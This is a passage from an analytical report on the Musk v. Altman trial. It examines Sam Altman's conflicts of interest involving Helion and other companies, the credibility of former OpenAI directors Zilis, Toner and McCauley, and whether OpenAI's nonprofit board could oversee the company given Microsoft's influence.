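Zilis's other worry about Altman involved his personal investments. While she was a director, he wanted OpenAI to consider buying power from Helion Energy, a company in Everett, Washington, that is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman chaired Helion's board and was one of its biggest investors, and Brockman also had a stake. Both therefore had a related-party interest, meaning a personal financial stake in a company that their own organization does business with.

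### The proposal and the stakes

Altman testified that he suggested a partnership with Helion to his fellow directors in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Zilis left the board in March 2023, so she learned of the proposal within a few months of ChatGPT's launch. *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that she recalled Helion was to be a "massive power provider" for OpenAI. It is unclear how much power or money was involved. OpenAI first signed an agreement with Helion in 2024, after Zilis and most of her fellow directors had left, so her testimony covers an early proposal, not the board's handling of the eventual agreement.

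Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in its $500 million funding round in 2021, GeekWire reported. In court he confirmed that he owned roughly a third of the company, a stake worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025.

Brockman acknowledged having his own stake in Helion, but its size is not public. In 2017 Altman gave him a share of Altman's family office, which manages Altman's private investments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026). The share was worth $10 million at the time. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, warned Musk that it might give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam".

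### What Zilis objected to

Critics of a deal like this may mean that someone hid his interest in it, that someone with an interest influenced the decision, or that the deal was a poor bet. A director who fully discloses his stake can still push his colleagues towards a deal that enriches him, and a board can make a poor bet even when nobody has a conflict of interest.

Zilis said the board knew about Altman's and Brockman's stakes and that neither man voted on approval, Local News Matters reported. She did not accuse either of hiding them. Her account helps Altman considerably, since Musk's side called her as a witness and she had close ties to Musk. But it is unclear whether the directors knew how big the stakes were. A director told only that the chief executive has an interest in a supplier may not realize that he has put $375 million into it.

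She said the discussion lacked "candor" and "substance". In the reported testimony, she did not explain what Altman had left out. The complaint about substance is easier to understand, because Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale and the proposal was unlike the other deals she had considered as a director. She said it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach.

Zilis accepted that OpenAI would need a great deal of electricity. She said people already expected power to become the main limit on building larger models, ahead of staff, chips and software. But Altman testified that it became clear only in 2023, after ChatGPT, that OpenAI would need much more computing power, as Elizabeth Lopatto reported in the live blog by Robertson and colleagues. If so, he suggested Helion slightly before the need was obvious, perhaps because he foresaw it or because, as Helion's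 chairman, he was looking for customers.

The deal was speculative, but other companies made similar bets. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from Helion by 2028, and the steelmaker Nucor agreed to develop a 500-megawatt fusion plant with the company (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, so its judgment was not fully independent, but Nucor's decision is harder to explain as a favour to Altman.

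The complaint about influence is the most serious of the three. Altman testified that he had vouched for Helion as a good deal while he was chief executive of OpenAI, the possible buyer, and chairman of Helion, the seller. He knew far more about Helion than the other directors, and it would have been strange to stop him from answering their questions. But they needed somebody without a stake to check his answers, and it is unclear whether anyone did. Leaving Altman and Brockman out of the vote did not solve this, because the remaining directors would still be relying on what they had been told.

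### What Altman meant by recusal

Altman said that he did not sign the 2024 agreement between OpenAI and Helion and that he was "recused from it on both sides". Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of a personal interest in it. When Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

Under that narrow definition, an executive could suggest a supplier, recommend it to colleagues and help negotiate the contract, and still count as recused as long as other people made the final decision.

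In May 2024, OpenAI made a $200 million deal for data from Reddit, the online discussion site. Altman took part in the negotiations although he was a major Reddit shareholder, which Molo called an "obvious conflict". Altman answered that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. Other people were in the room with him, and the board was to approve the final terms. He described this arrangement as a "standard corporate recusal".

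If the board agreed to all of this beforehand, Altman did not deceive it. But most people would not say he had recused himself from a deal he helped negotiate. When he or OpenAI says he was recused from something, it is unclear from that alone which parts of the work he stayed out of.

Molo also showed jurors a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested. His remaining stakes in them were worth more than $2 billion in total. The reported figures vary enormously:

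| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Reported dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | About $1.65 billion | First agreement in 2024, second in March 2026 |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | A deal, terms not reported |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-aging drugs) | $258 million | A deal, terms not reported |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
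| Reddit (online discussion) | None; worth over $600 million at its 2024 stock market launch | $200 million data deal |

The Cerebras contract is the largest in the table, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was tiny by his standards. Brockman also owned Cerebras shares, including when OpenAI was discussing buying the company. Helion deserves the most attention because Altman had the most to gain from it.

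Altman has no direct shares in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). His lack of direct shares makes his incentives worse in related-party deals, though people often cite it as a sign that he isn't in it for the money. If OpenAI paid Helion too much, Altman would gain as an owner of Helion and lose little through OpenAI.

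Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. Taylor could speak from experience only about the period after he joined the board in November 2023. His testimony suggests that the new board knew about Altman's stakes in these companies, but it has little bearing on how far Altman should go in promoting them.

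A later proposal raises that problem more sharply than anything Zilis described. Altman suggested that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026). Some employees reportedly avoided the online channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their comments would end up in court.

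At that price, $500 million would have bought OpenAI less than 1.5% of Helion. Altman's own stake, worth $1.65 billion when investors valued the company at $5.4 billion, would have risen to around $10 billion on paper. In June 2026, investors led by Thrive Capital, which had also invested in OpenAI, put money into Helion at a valuation of $15.5 billion, less than half of what Altman had reportedly suggested. He may sincerely have thought Helion was worth $35 billion, but an owner who gains from a higher price shouldn't be the person proposing it.

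### A non-binding roadmap

Brockman testified that the Helion deal was a "non-binding" roadmap for future agreements. Altman said OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion, and that the 2024 agreement gave it an opportunity to do so later.

This is a good answer to the complaint that OpenAI made a reckless bet, because OpenAI risked little if it could walk away. It is less convincing about the conflict of interest. Helion had no revenue, and a startup in that position can attract investors with the prospect of a huge customer, even if the customer never has to buy anything. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's interest raised Helion's value, since investors also knew about the Microsoft contract and the rising demand for electricity from data centers.

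By March 2026, OpenAI and Helion were discussing a much larger deal. OpenAI might receive 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*, which relied on a single-source Axios report. Helion, which had not finished its first plant, would need ten plants of the size planned with Nucor to supply 5 gigawatts.

Altman left Helion's board that month. According to Business Today (2026), he wrote that he would "still be recused from negotiations" because of his financial interest, but that his departure would make governance easier for both companies. In May he testified that he knew of a second agreement, made in March, but was not familiar with its details.

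Someone who had really stepped aside would not know the details, and this looks like a stricter recusal than the one over Reddit. But it can't be complete, because Altman also testified that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. Every decision he makes about buying electricity elsewhere affects how much OpenAI might need from Helion.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

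The former directors' complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies under OpenAI's name, was different because they said Altman had not disclosed his interest in it. In her 2024 podcast interview, Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Altman told jurors he never received any money from the fund. He said he had "temporarily" been its general partner, the party that manages a fund and decides what it buys. He was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and he said giving the role to anyone with equity would have had "adverse tax consequences".

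The tax explanation is plausible, and it makes the arrangement look more like paperwork than a scheme to get rich. But it explains only why Altman held the position, not why he hadn't told the directors about it, which was Toner's complaint. He could easily have emailed them the tax reason. Control of a fund is also worth disclosing even if the person in control takes no profit, because he can choose which startups get money and the benefit of OpenAI's name.

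It is unclear whether Altman has ever said that he told the board. If he did tell the board, a dated email or meeting minutes would confirm it. For now, Toner's complaint about the fund is a better example of missing disclosure than Helion, though a less dramatic one if Altman made no money from the fund.

The board's limited knowledge of Altman's other investments seems to have played some part in his dismissal. The House committee quoted Journal reporting that directors were troubled by how "little they knew" about his holdings and whether these created conflicts. This fits Zilis's account, since directors could have known about Helion but very little about the rest of his portfolio. But the committee went too far when its letter gave his investments as the reason the board asked him to step down, because Toner testified that there was no single cause.

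### Inquiries, conflict rules and Helion in late 2026

OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, and the board's audit committee now reviews possible conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. OpenAI had not disclosed the details by May 2026, according to the House committee's letter, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules would stop an executive from proposing a deal with his own company or only from voting on it.

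The House committee's chairman, James Comer, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026, during the trial. Comer asked for a briefing on the audit committee and all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 by 22 May. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI complied or the House committee has reached any conclusions.

Four days later, ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public. They wrote that Altman had "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. The SEC declined to comment. All ten are Republicans, as is Comer, who had supported Musk's government cost-cutting project in 2025. Comer and the attorneys general were requesting scrutiny, and their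 letters relied heavily on the Journal's reporting, so the letters add little new evidence against Altman.

A separate, larger investigation by 42 attorneys general concerns user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Stan also reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially that June to go public. A public version of that filing should eventually show more about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its executives have invested.

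Helion has meanwhile become more valuable and less certain about its schedule. Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that in September the company was hedging on when it would sell electricity from fusion. In October it was seeking up to $175 million from the federal government in return for a minority stake, according to EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026). That award still needed a final agreement. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has signed a binding contract to buy Helion's power.

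## How far the former directors can be believed

Zilis, who complained about ChatGPT and Helion, has four children with Musk, the plaintiff, and that tie could have led her to shade the truth in his favour. Toner and McCauley had no comparable connection to him, but they lost their board seats after dismissing Altman and had their own decision to defend. Even honest people in that position may remember events in the way that best justifies what they did.

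### Zilis's ties to Musk

After graduating from Yale, Zilis worked at IBM and then invested in AI companies for Bloomberg's venture fund. In OpenAI's early days, Brockman offered to make her its chief operating officer. She declined because it had no products yet, and instead advised it for ten hours a week without pay. She met Musk at OpenAI, and from 2017 she also worked for what she called his "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI" (Lopatto, 2026, *Musk’s biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*). She is now an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company.

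Zilis's emails show that she sometimes kept information from OpenAI's other founders for Musk's benefit. On 20 August 2017, she wrote that OpenAI would probably realize that week that his $5 million payment for the quarter was on hold. Musk told Brockman and Sutskever about the hold on 1 September. He also seems to have suggested putting Zilis and two of his aides on OpenAI's board, which would have given him control of it. Zilis wrote to one of the aides that she had not mentioned this to the OpenAI team.

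When Musk left the board in February 2018, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself. She added that the "trust game is about to get tricky". Musk answered "close and friendly" and said he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, Luciano-Adams reported.

The exchange shows that Zilis had offered to be Musk's source of information about OpenAI before Altman invited her to become a director. She didn't join the board until 2020, so it can't be evidence that she broke a director's duty.

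Zilis had twins with Musk through IVF in 2021, while she was on the board. She did not tell the other directors who the father was. In July 2022, Business Insider told her it was about to publish the story. She called her own father, who hadn't known either, and then Altman.

Zilis said that she and Musk had agreed on complete confidentiality and that being publicly linked to him would put their children at risk. This is a good reason for not telling the public but a weaker one for not telling her fellow directors, who needed to know that one of them had children with a former director who had fallen out with the company. Zilis later criticized Altman for withholding information the board needed, as she had done on this subject.

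Her resignation raises a similar problem. In February 2023 she texted a friend that she had to leave the board because Musk's "effort has become well-known", referring to the rival company that became xAI. She wrote that there was "nothing to be done" once the father of her children was starting a competitor and would hire people from OpenAI. She seems to have left because other people had found out about Musk's plans, not because she had just learned of them. In an article on Wang's live-updates page, CNN's Hadas Gold reported that OpenAI alleged she had known of the plans while she was still a director. If so, she should have told the board at once, particularly as it was considering Microsoft's $10 billion investment that winter.

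### Zilis as a plaintiff

Zilis joined Musk's lawsuit as a co-plaintiff in November 2024 and dropped out at her own request before the trial. Musk's lawyers represented her when she testified. By then she had no claim of her own to win, but Musk, who lived with her part of the time, still did.

Musk and Zilis had also asked the California attorney general for relator status, which would have let them sue in the state's name. This can matter in a charity case because the state, not a donor, normally enforces a charity's obligations. The attorney general's office refused in a decision served on 14 April 2025, which the defendants filed with the court in OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

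The California attorney general's office did not see how Musk's lawsuit served the state's public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). It also wrote that Musk appeared to want "the charitable assets for his own use", whereas a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). Two months earlier, a group led by xAI had offered to take over OpenAI.

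Musk replied that the California attorney general's office had misunderstood both his complaint and the investors' bid (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI*). In June the office refused to reconsider, writing that there was "no statutory basis" for doing so (quoted in MLex, 2025, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*).

The decision concerned who should sue for the public, so it is not a finding that Zilis was untruthful. It matters to her credibility mainly because she had applied to sue Altman in the name of California, which a former director who was merely uneasy about his communication would not normally do.

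### Eddy's cross-examination

Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, questioned Zilis at length and repeatedly read from her deposition. She was trying to impeach Zilis, that is, to show that her answers in court conflicted with an earlier statement or a document.

One conflict in Zilis's testimony concerned the 2018 text. She told jurors that Musk and the other founders were going through a "weird half breakup" and that she had been asking whether, "in his heart of hearts, he wanted to continue". She had not remembered this at her deposition. She said she now recalled certain messages because she had reviewed the documents many times. When Eddy remarked that her "long-lost memories" had been recovered, Musk's lawyers objected, and the judge upheld the objection.

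Zilis's explanation doesn't fit her exchange with Musk very well. She had asked him how to keep information flowing, and his answer included a plan to recruit OpenAI's staff. Rereading old messages does bring back memories, though, and lawyers expect witnesses to prepare.

By contrast, she remembered less at the trial about how she came to resign. At the deposition she described a call in which Altman told her he had heard that Musk was starting a competing venture. She said she had replied, "Well if that's true, this is the time to resign." By the trial she had forgotten the call. The word "if" suggests that she wasn't sure about Musk's plans, but in her texts to her friend she treated them as fact. She might have checked with Musk between the call and the texts, but it seems more likely that she already knew during the call.

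Robertson and colleagues described many of the differences between Zilis's answers in court and at her deposition as slight. Lopatto, who was in the courtroom, thought the memories Zilis had recovered all helped Musk. She concluded that Zilis's "primary allegiance was and is to Musk" and that one might as well assume Zilis was saying what he wanted to hear.

Lopatto's conclusion is persuasive on Musk's plans and on what Zilis told him, because Zilis's own messages from the time support it. It is a weaker reason to reject everything else Zilis said, because none of the reported conflicts with her deposition concerns ChatGPT or Helion.

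### What can be said for Zilis

Altman and Brockman knew from July 2022 that Musk was the father of Zilis's twins. Brockman testified that other directors wanted to remove her from the board but that he and Altman voted to let her stay. "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control," he said. It is hard for them to argue that her ties to Musk made her unfit to judge what happened on the board, because they had decided to keep her on it four months before ChatGPT came out.

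The trust Zilis's colleagues placed in her is limited evidence, though. Brockman said she had described her relationship with Musk as "entirely platonic". In court she said there had been a romantic "one-off" years earlier, before she and Musk became friends and colleagues. Both statements could be accurate, since she may have been describing the relationship as it stood in 2022, but the first left out something her colleagues would have wanted to know. They also could not take xAI into account, because Musk had not yet founded it.

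The vote also means that some of the directors who later heard her complain about the ChatGPT launch had recently wanted her gone. It is unclear who they were, but the outside directors evidently would not back one another on everything.

Zilis denied passing information to Musk. Asked whether doing so was part of her job while she was on the board, she said, "Certainly not." She also said she had not discussed her OpenAI work with him in those years. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told reporters that she had been in a position to give Musk information, "which she did".

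The best evidence against her denial may be a text she sent Musk about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, telling him that the structure was not designed for maximum profit and that Microsoft was not in control. When Eddy showed her the text, Zilis accepted that she had written it but said, "It's not in my neurons." OpenAI made its first deal with Microsoft in 2019, before she became a director, and others in 2021 and 2023, while she was one. It is unclear which deal the text was about, but if it was either of the later two, her denial is wrong.

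When a lawyer asked whether her loyalties had been divided, Zilis said that she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity" (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*). She may well have meant it, but her answer doesn't show whether they were, because someone who believed that Musk would handle AI more responsibly than Altman could sincerely say the same while helping Musk.

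Her answers that hurt Musk are better evidence of her honesty. She said that Altman and Brockman had disclosed their stakes in Helion and had not voted on the deal. She also conceded to Eddy that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or not to create a for-profit subsidiary, a point central to Musk's case. Local News Matters reported that she generally accepted what the old documents said and offered to put them in context. Even Lopatto thought she had done better under cross-examination than any earlier witness. The documents left her little choice on some of these points, but a witness inventing complaints to help Musk could easily have claimed that Altman hid his stake in Helion.

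Eddy's side could also point to the text Zilis sent Altman on the day of his dismissal, saying she was "sending all of my positive vibes your way". That fits poorly with her account of a board that had been extremely concerned about him. On the other hand, Musk had launched xAI by then, and Zilis was still writing kindly to the chief executive of its main competitor, so she apparently did not adopt all of Musk's quarrels, at least in 2023.

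Zilis later became more critical of OpenAI. She testified that her views changed after Musk criticized the Microsoft investment and Nadella helped to restore Altman. She was also troubled that directors who had voted to dismiss Altman were "expelled" and that, in her view, the law firm OpenAI hired had not told the public what really happened. She had left the board months before the dismissal, so these are the opinions of an outsider close to Musk. Her testimony about the winter of 2022 to 2023 is more useful because she was still on the board.

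### Toner and McCauley

As far as is known, neither Toner nor McCauley joined Musk's lawsuit, worked for him or had a family connection to him. Musk's lawyers used the two women's depositions because the testimony helped him, but this doesn't mean either woman wanted him to win.

Toner had also made most of her accusations before anyone questioned her in this case. She made the ChatGPT complaint in a May 2024 podcast interview, more than two months before Musk filed his federal suit. Robertson and colleagues noticed that her testimony overlapped with the interview. Musk's lawyers are therefore unlikely to have influenced her account. Her account could still be wrong, since a person can repeat the same mistake for years, and someone who has made an accusation in public has a reason to stand by it.

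Their main stake was their own reputations, because if Altman had been honest with them, they had nearly destroyed OpenAI without good reason. They also had reason to resent the outcome, which left Altman back in charge and both of them off the board.

The resentment can't explain the original accusation. When the board announced on 17 November 2023 that Altman had not been consistently candid, both women still had their seats and expected to keep them. But the announcement didn't mention ChatGPT or safety reviews. Those details became public after the women had lost their seats, when they had more reason to choose the examples that made Altman look worst.

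Toner's concessions make her more believable. She admitted that the directors had not heard Altman's side, and she defended the talks about a merger with Anthropic rather than playing them down. A witness who mainly wanted to protect herself would probably have been vaguer about both. She is less convincing about Altman's motives than about his actions, as when she concluded that he was not motivated to help the board with its oversight.

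McCauley is harder to assess because some of her strongest testimony was second-hand, and on ChatGPT she only agreed with a lawyer's description. She is a useful witness to what the directors believed when they voted, but she adds less than Toner to the evidence about what Altman said or did not say.

### What jurors could learn from a deposition

Toner and McCauley testified in depositions, where lawyers for both sides can question a witness under oath, so they risked a perjury charge if they lied, just as Zilis did. But Musk's lawyers offered the recording of Toner, and jurors saw only one hour that lawyers had selected from hours of questioning. Federal rules let the opposing side have other passages played if fairness requires jurors to consider them with the excerpt. Jurors did hear Toner's admissions about the board's process, so the selection wasn't entirely favourable to Musk.

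Editing can still mislead without changing a witness's words, because a lawyer may leave out the question that prompted an answer or a qualification that came later. McCauley's "Yes" about ChatGPT would be stronger evidence if it followed a long description of the launch than if it was one of many quick answers to a list of questions.

Jurors also learned less from recorded testimony than they would have from a witness in the room. Before Toner's video, Judge Gonzalez Rogers told them she would stop the recording and have them all stand and stretch if she saw anyone falling asleep.

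Eddy could catch Zilis in contradictions because Zilis had answered questions at a deposition and then again in court. Toner and McCauley answered only at their depositions. Their testimony looks more consistent partly because no lawyer had a second chance to question them, so it doesn't prove that their memories were better. What Toner said about ChatGPT in a podcast interview matches her testimony, but an interviewer doesn't press for inconsistencies as a hostile lawyer would.

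### The ChatGPT claim without Zilis

One way to judge how much Zilis's credibility matters is to see what remains of the directors' complaint about ChatGPT without her testimony.

| Part of the complaint | Who testified to it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the outside directors before the launch | Zilis, Toner and McCauley | Altman disputed Toner's account in 2024 but did not claim to have told them |
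| Toner found out from Twitter | Toner | She gave the same account on the 2024 podcast |
| The "entire board" voiced "extreme concern" | Zilis | McCauley agreed that the launch was one reason for the dismissal; Toner said she was not surprised |
| The directors discussed the launch at a board meeting | Zilis | It is unconfirmed whether any minutes are public |

The central fact doesn't depend on her testimony, but without it there would be no evidence that the directors protested at the time. That evidence matters a good deal to the case against Altman, because if nobody complained that winter, he could more easily say he hadn't known that the directors expected to hear about such launches.

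Zilis's testimony may also be less independent of Toner's account than it seems. Toner's podcast interview was widely reported two years before Zilis testified, and Zilis had been a party to the lawsuit and had studied its documents, so she could have absorbed some of what Toner said without meaning to. But the meeting and the "extreme concern" are not in the reported parts of Toner's interview or testimony, so Zilis presumably either remembered them or made them up.

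OpenAI's lawyers do not seem to have challenged her on any of this. Local News Matters described five main points in Eddy's cross-examination: whether anyone had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, whether Brockman and Sutskever had committed to stay, Zilis's vote for the 2023 Microsoft deal, Musk's plans for an AI laboratory at Tesla, and what Musk knew about the for-profit arm. ChatGPT was not among them. Eddy used the deposition transcript freely, so if Zilis had described the launch differently there, Eddy had good reason to read that passage to the jury.

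The lawyer's silence about the launch only mildly supports Zilis's account. Each side had limited time, and the launch had little to do with the terms of Musk's donations. A good lawyer may also choose not to challenge a damaging story because doing so gives the witness a chance to repeat it.

### How each side used the directors in closing

By the last week of the trial, both sides were asking jurors to decide mainly whom they trusted. Gonzalez Rogers had said that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026).

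On 14 May, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked jurors whether they would walk across a bridge over a deep chasm if it were built on Altman's "version of truth". He said five people who had known Altman for years had "called him a liar under oath". The five were Musk, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, according to CP24's *Musk, OpenAI lawyers begin closing arguments in landmark trial* (2026).

Local News Matters reported that Molo cited three former directors who had testified to Altman's lies. He probably meant Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, not Zilis. Zilis had complained about poor communication and too little discussion of Helion, but there is no report that she called Altman a liar. Molo may also have seen little advantage in reminding jurors of the witness who was closest to his client.

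The evidence was weaker than a count of five witnesses suggests. Musk was the plaintiff, and the other four were not independent of one another, since much of what the directors knew came from Murati. Her reported answers were milder than Molo's summary, though she did say Altman had told her something untrue.

According to Local News Matters, Savitt accepted that board members had said harsh things about Altman in November 2023 and that OpenAI had problems to address, but he suggested that these were not about safety. He did not tell jurors that the former directors had lied. This was sensible, since he could win without making jurors choose between Altman and several of his former colleagues. But his suggestion about safety was only partly accurate, because Toner's and McCauley's complaints included what Altman had told the board about safety reviews.

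Eddy said in closing that every other important witness supported Altman. Her claim was strong on the terms of Musk's donations, partly because Zilis had conceded that she knew of no promise. That concession carried extra weight because Zilis had strong reasons to help Musk. But Eddy's claim was wrong about the testimony on Altman's dismissal, since Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati had all contradicted the idea that he was reliably honest with the people around him.

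## Whether the nonprofit board could oversee the company

Even if Toner and McCauley were right about Altman, a more honest chief executive might not have solved the board's problem. The directors used their legal power to dismiss him, but he was back within five days. They had few ways to find things out for themselves, and they could not enforce a decision that both the staff and Microsoft opposed.

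A candid chief executive would have told the directors about ChatGPT and the India test, which would have addressed many of their complaints. But candor would not have made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft or its employees less keen to sell their shares, so the directors would have had much the same trouble if they had tried to replace him against the staff's wishes.

### What directors owe a nonprofit

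Schizer, the nonprofit expert hired by Musk's side, told jurors that directors must serve a nonprofit with care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. Care broadly means getting the relevant facts and thinking about them before deciding. Loyalty means putting the organization's interests ahead of one's own. Fidelity to mission means serving the nonprofit's purpose, since it has no owners to make money for. Schizer said directors may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission.

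Directors need information to oversee the company. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, Schizer said that the board and the chief executive "need to be partnering", and that a chief executive who withholds information about product launches or safety reviews is "a big problem". He also considered it unacceptable for Altman to give the board incomplete or unreliable information.

The duty of care also makes the directors partly responsible for keeping themselves informed. Once they learned of ChatGPT from outside the boardroom, they knew Altman might not tell them about releases, and they could have asked him for a regular written list of planned ones. It is unclear whether they did. Toner's remark that she was used to the board being poorly informed is a criticism of Altman, but it doesn't reflect well on the board either.

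On skipped safety reviews, Schizer argued that OpenAI had to follow its own safety rules because it had made safety part of its mission. "What matters is the process issue," he said, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A chief executive who can waive a model's review whenever he feels confident has replaced the rule with his own judgment, even if the model turns out to be safe.

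Schizer estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far, at $1,500 an hour, Piedmont Exedra reported. He had never testified as an expert before. His fee is a reason for some caution, but a bigger limitation is that his opinions were hypothetical and took Molo's version of events as given. If OpenAI did send GPT-4 Turbo for review, as Murati testified, his opinion about releasing it without review doesn't apply to what happened. His reasoning still applies to the India test, although Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, went ahead with that test without approval.

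On cross-examination, Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he didn't need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit board's responsibilities are. Jackson then brought up the nonprofit's stake of about $200 billion in the for-profit arm and asked whether the nonprofit lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission. Schizer said it could have had more money if the board had done its job.

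An OpenAI lawyer compared OpenAI to Schizer's own university, Columbia, which takes in about $2 billion from hospital operations and more than $1 billion in tuition, and has a $16 billion endowment. The lawyer asked whether that meant Columbia had strayed from education and research. In their live coverage, Lopatto and Field described this as more effective than the earlier questions about Schizer's expertise and pay.

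The comparison shows that a charity can run a large business without betraying its purpose, but neither it nor the $200 billion shows that the board could oversee OpenAI. A very rich charity can still be unaware of what its subsidiary is about to release. GeekWire reported that Nadella acknowledged he was not aware of the nonprofit having any full-time employees before March 2026.

OpenAI called its own experts. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, found that 92% of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. In most of the cases he examined, the nonprofit had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit did, according to Local News Matters. He gave the example of a trust that runs a school for poor children in Pennsylvania and owns the much larger Hershey candy company. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, said Schizer had repeatedly been wrong.

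Hemel's evidence is good evidence that OpenAI's legal structure was not bizarre, but it is weaker evidence about practical control. Hershey's workers could not easily move to a supplier that already had the recipes, the factory and the right to sell the chocolate, whereas OpenAI's employees had something close to that option in November 2023.

### Why the dismissal did not last

The employees' pending share sale gave them a strong reason to want Altman back quickly. The directors were also losing the argument inside the company. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". The employees' anger and worry about money were more of a threat because they had somewhere to go together.

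Microsoft gave them somewhere to go. Nadella described three deals, in 2019, 2021 and 2023, through which Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion of it in the last one. It also supplied cloud computing and custom-built supercomputers. In return, Piedmont Exedra reported, it received:

- a license to build products from OpenAI's technology, described as exclusive although OpenAI could do the same
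- a share of profits, payments for its cloud services and a return on its investment
- the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI
- the right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialized its technology

Nadella had sensible reasons for wanting these things. He testified that Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so backing OpenAI meant diverting computing power from its own AI teams. In an internal April 2022 email, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to end up like IBM, with OpenAI as the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft for its personal computers' operating system, and Microsoft became the more powerful company.

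These protections also weakened the nonprofit board. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and it already had the computers and a license to the technology. The employees could therefore threaten to leave and continue much of their work at Microsoft, which would have left the directors with legal control of a company with few people in it.

Nadella said he made the offer because employees were planning to quit en masse, according to California Insider. He wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a competitor. He had not known about the dismissal in advance and thought a director should have called him first. "It was amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he said, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

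His complaint is partly fair, because anyone planning to replace OpenAI's chief executive should have thought carefully about the company that ran its computers. But the directors had reason to fear that a warning to Nadella would reach Altman. It's also a bad sign for a board's independence if the board can't safely dismiss its chief executive without first consulting the largest investor.

Nadella had some influence over who would join the board next. He objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who became a director in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The board was legally free to ignore him, but it may not have felt free to after nearly losing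 its staff to Microsoft.

### "Below them, above them, around them"

During the crisis, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher on a podcast that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Lopatto and Field reported that Zilis took this to mean complete control, which she found "terrifying" because it was not what she and others had fought for.

Nadella told jurors that he had been talking about technology. "Below" meant the computing power that OpenAI ran on, "around" meant the programming interface customers used to access its models, and "above" meant Microsoft products such as the Copilot assistant. He wanted to reassure customers who were asking whether everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared.

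His explanation is believable, and it fits the words better than a boast about controlling the board would. But it also supports Zilis's worry. Microsoft could reassure its customers because it could keep going without OpenAI. OpenAI would have struggled without Microsoft, so Microsoft could have a great deal of influence over the board without having a vote on it.

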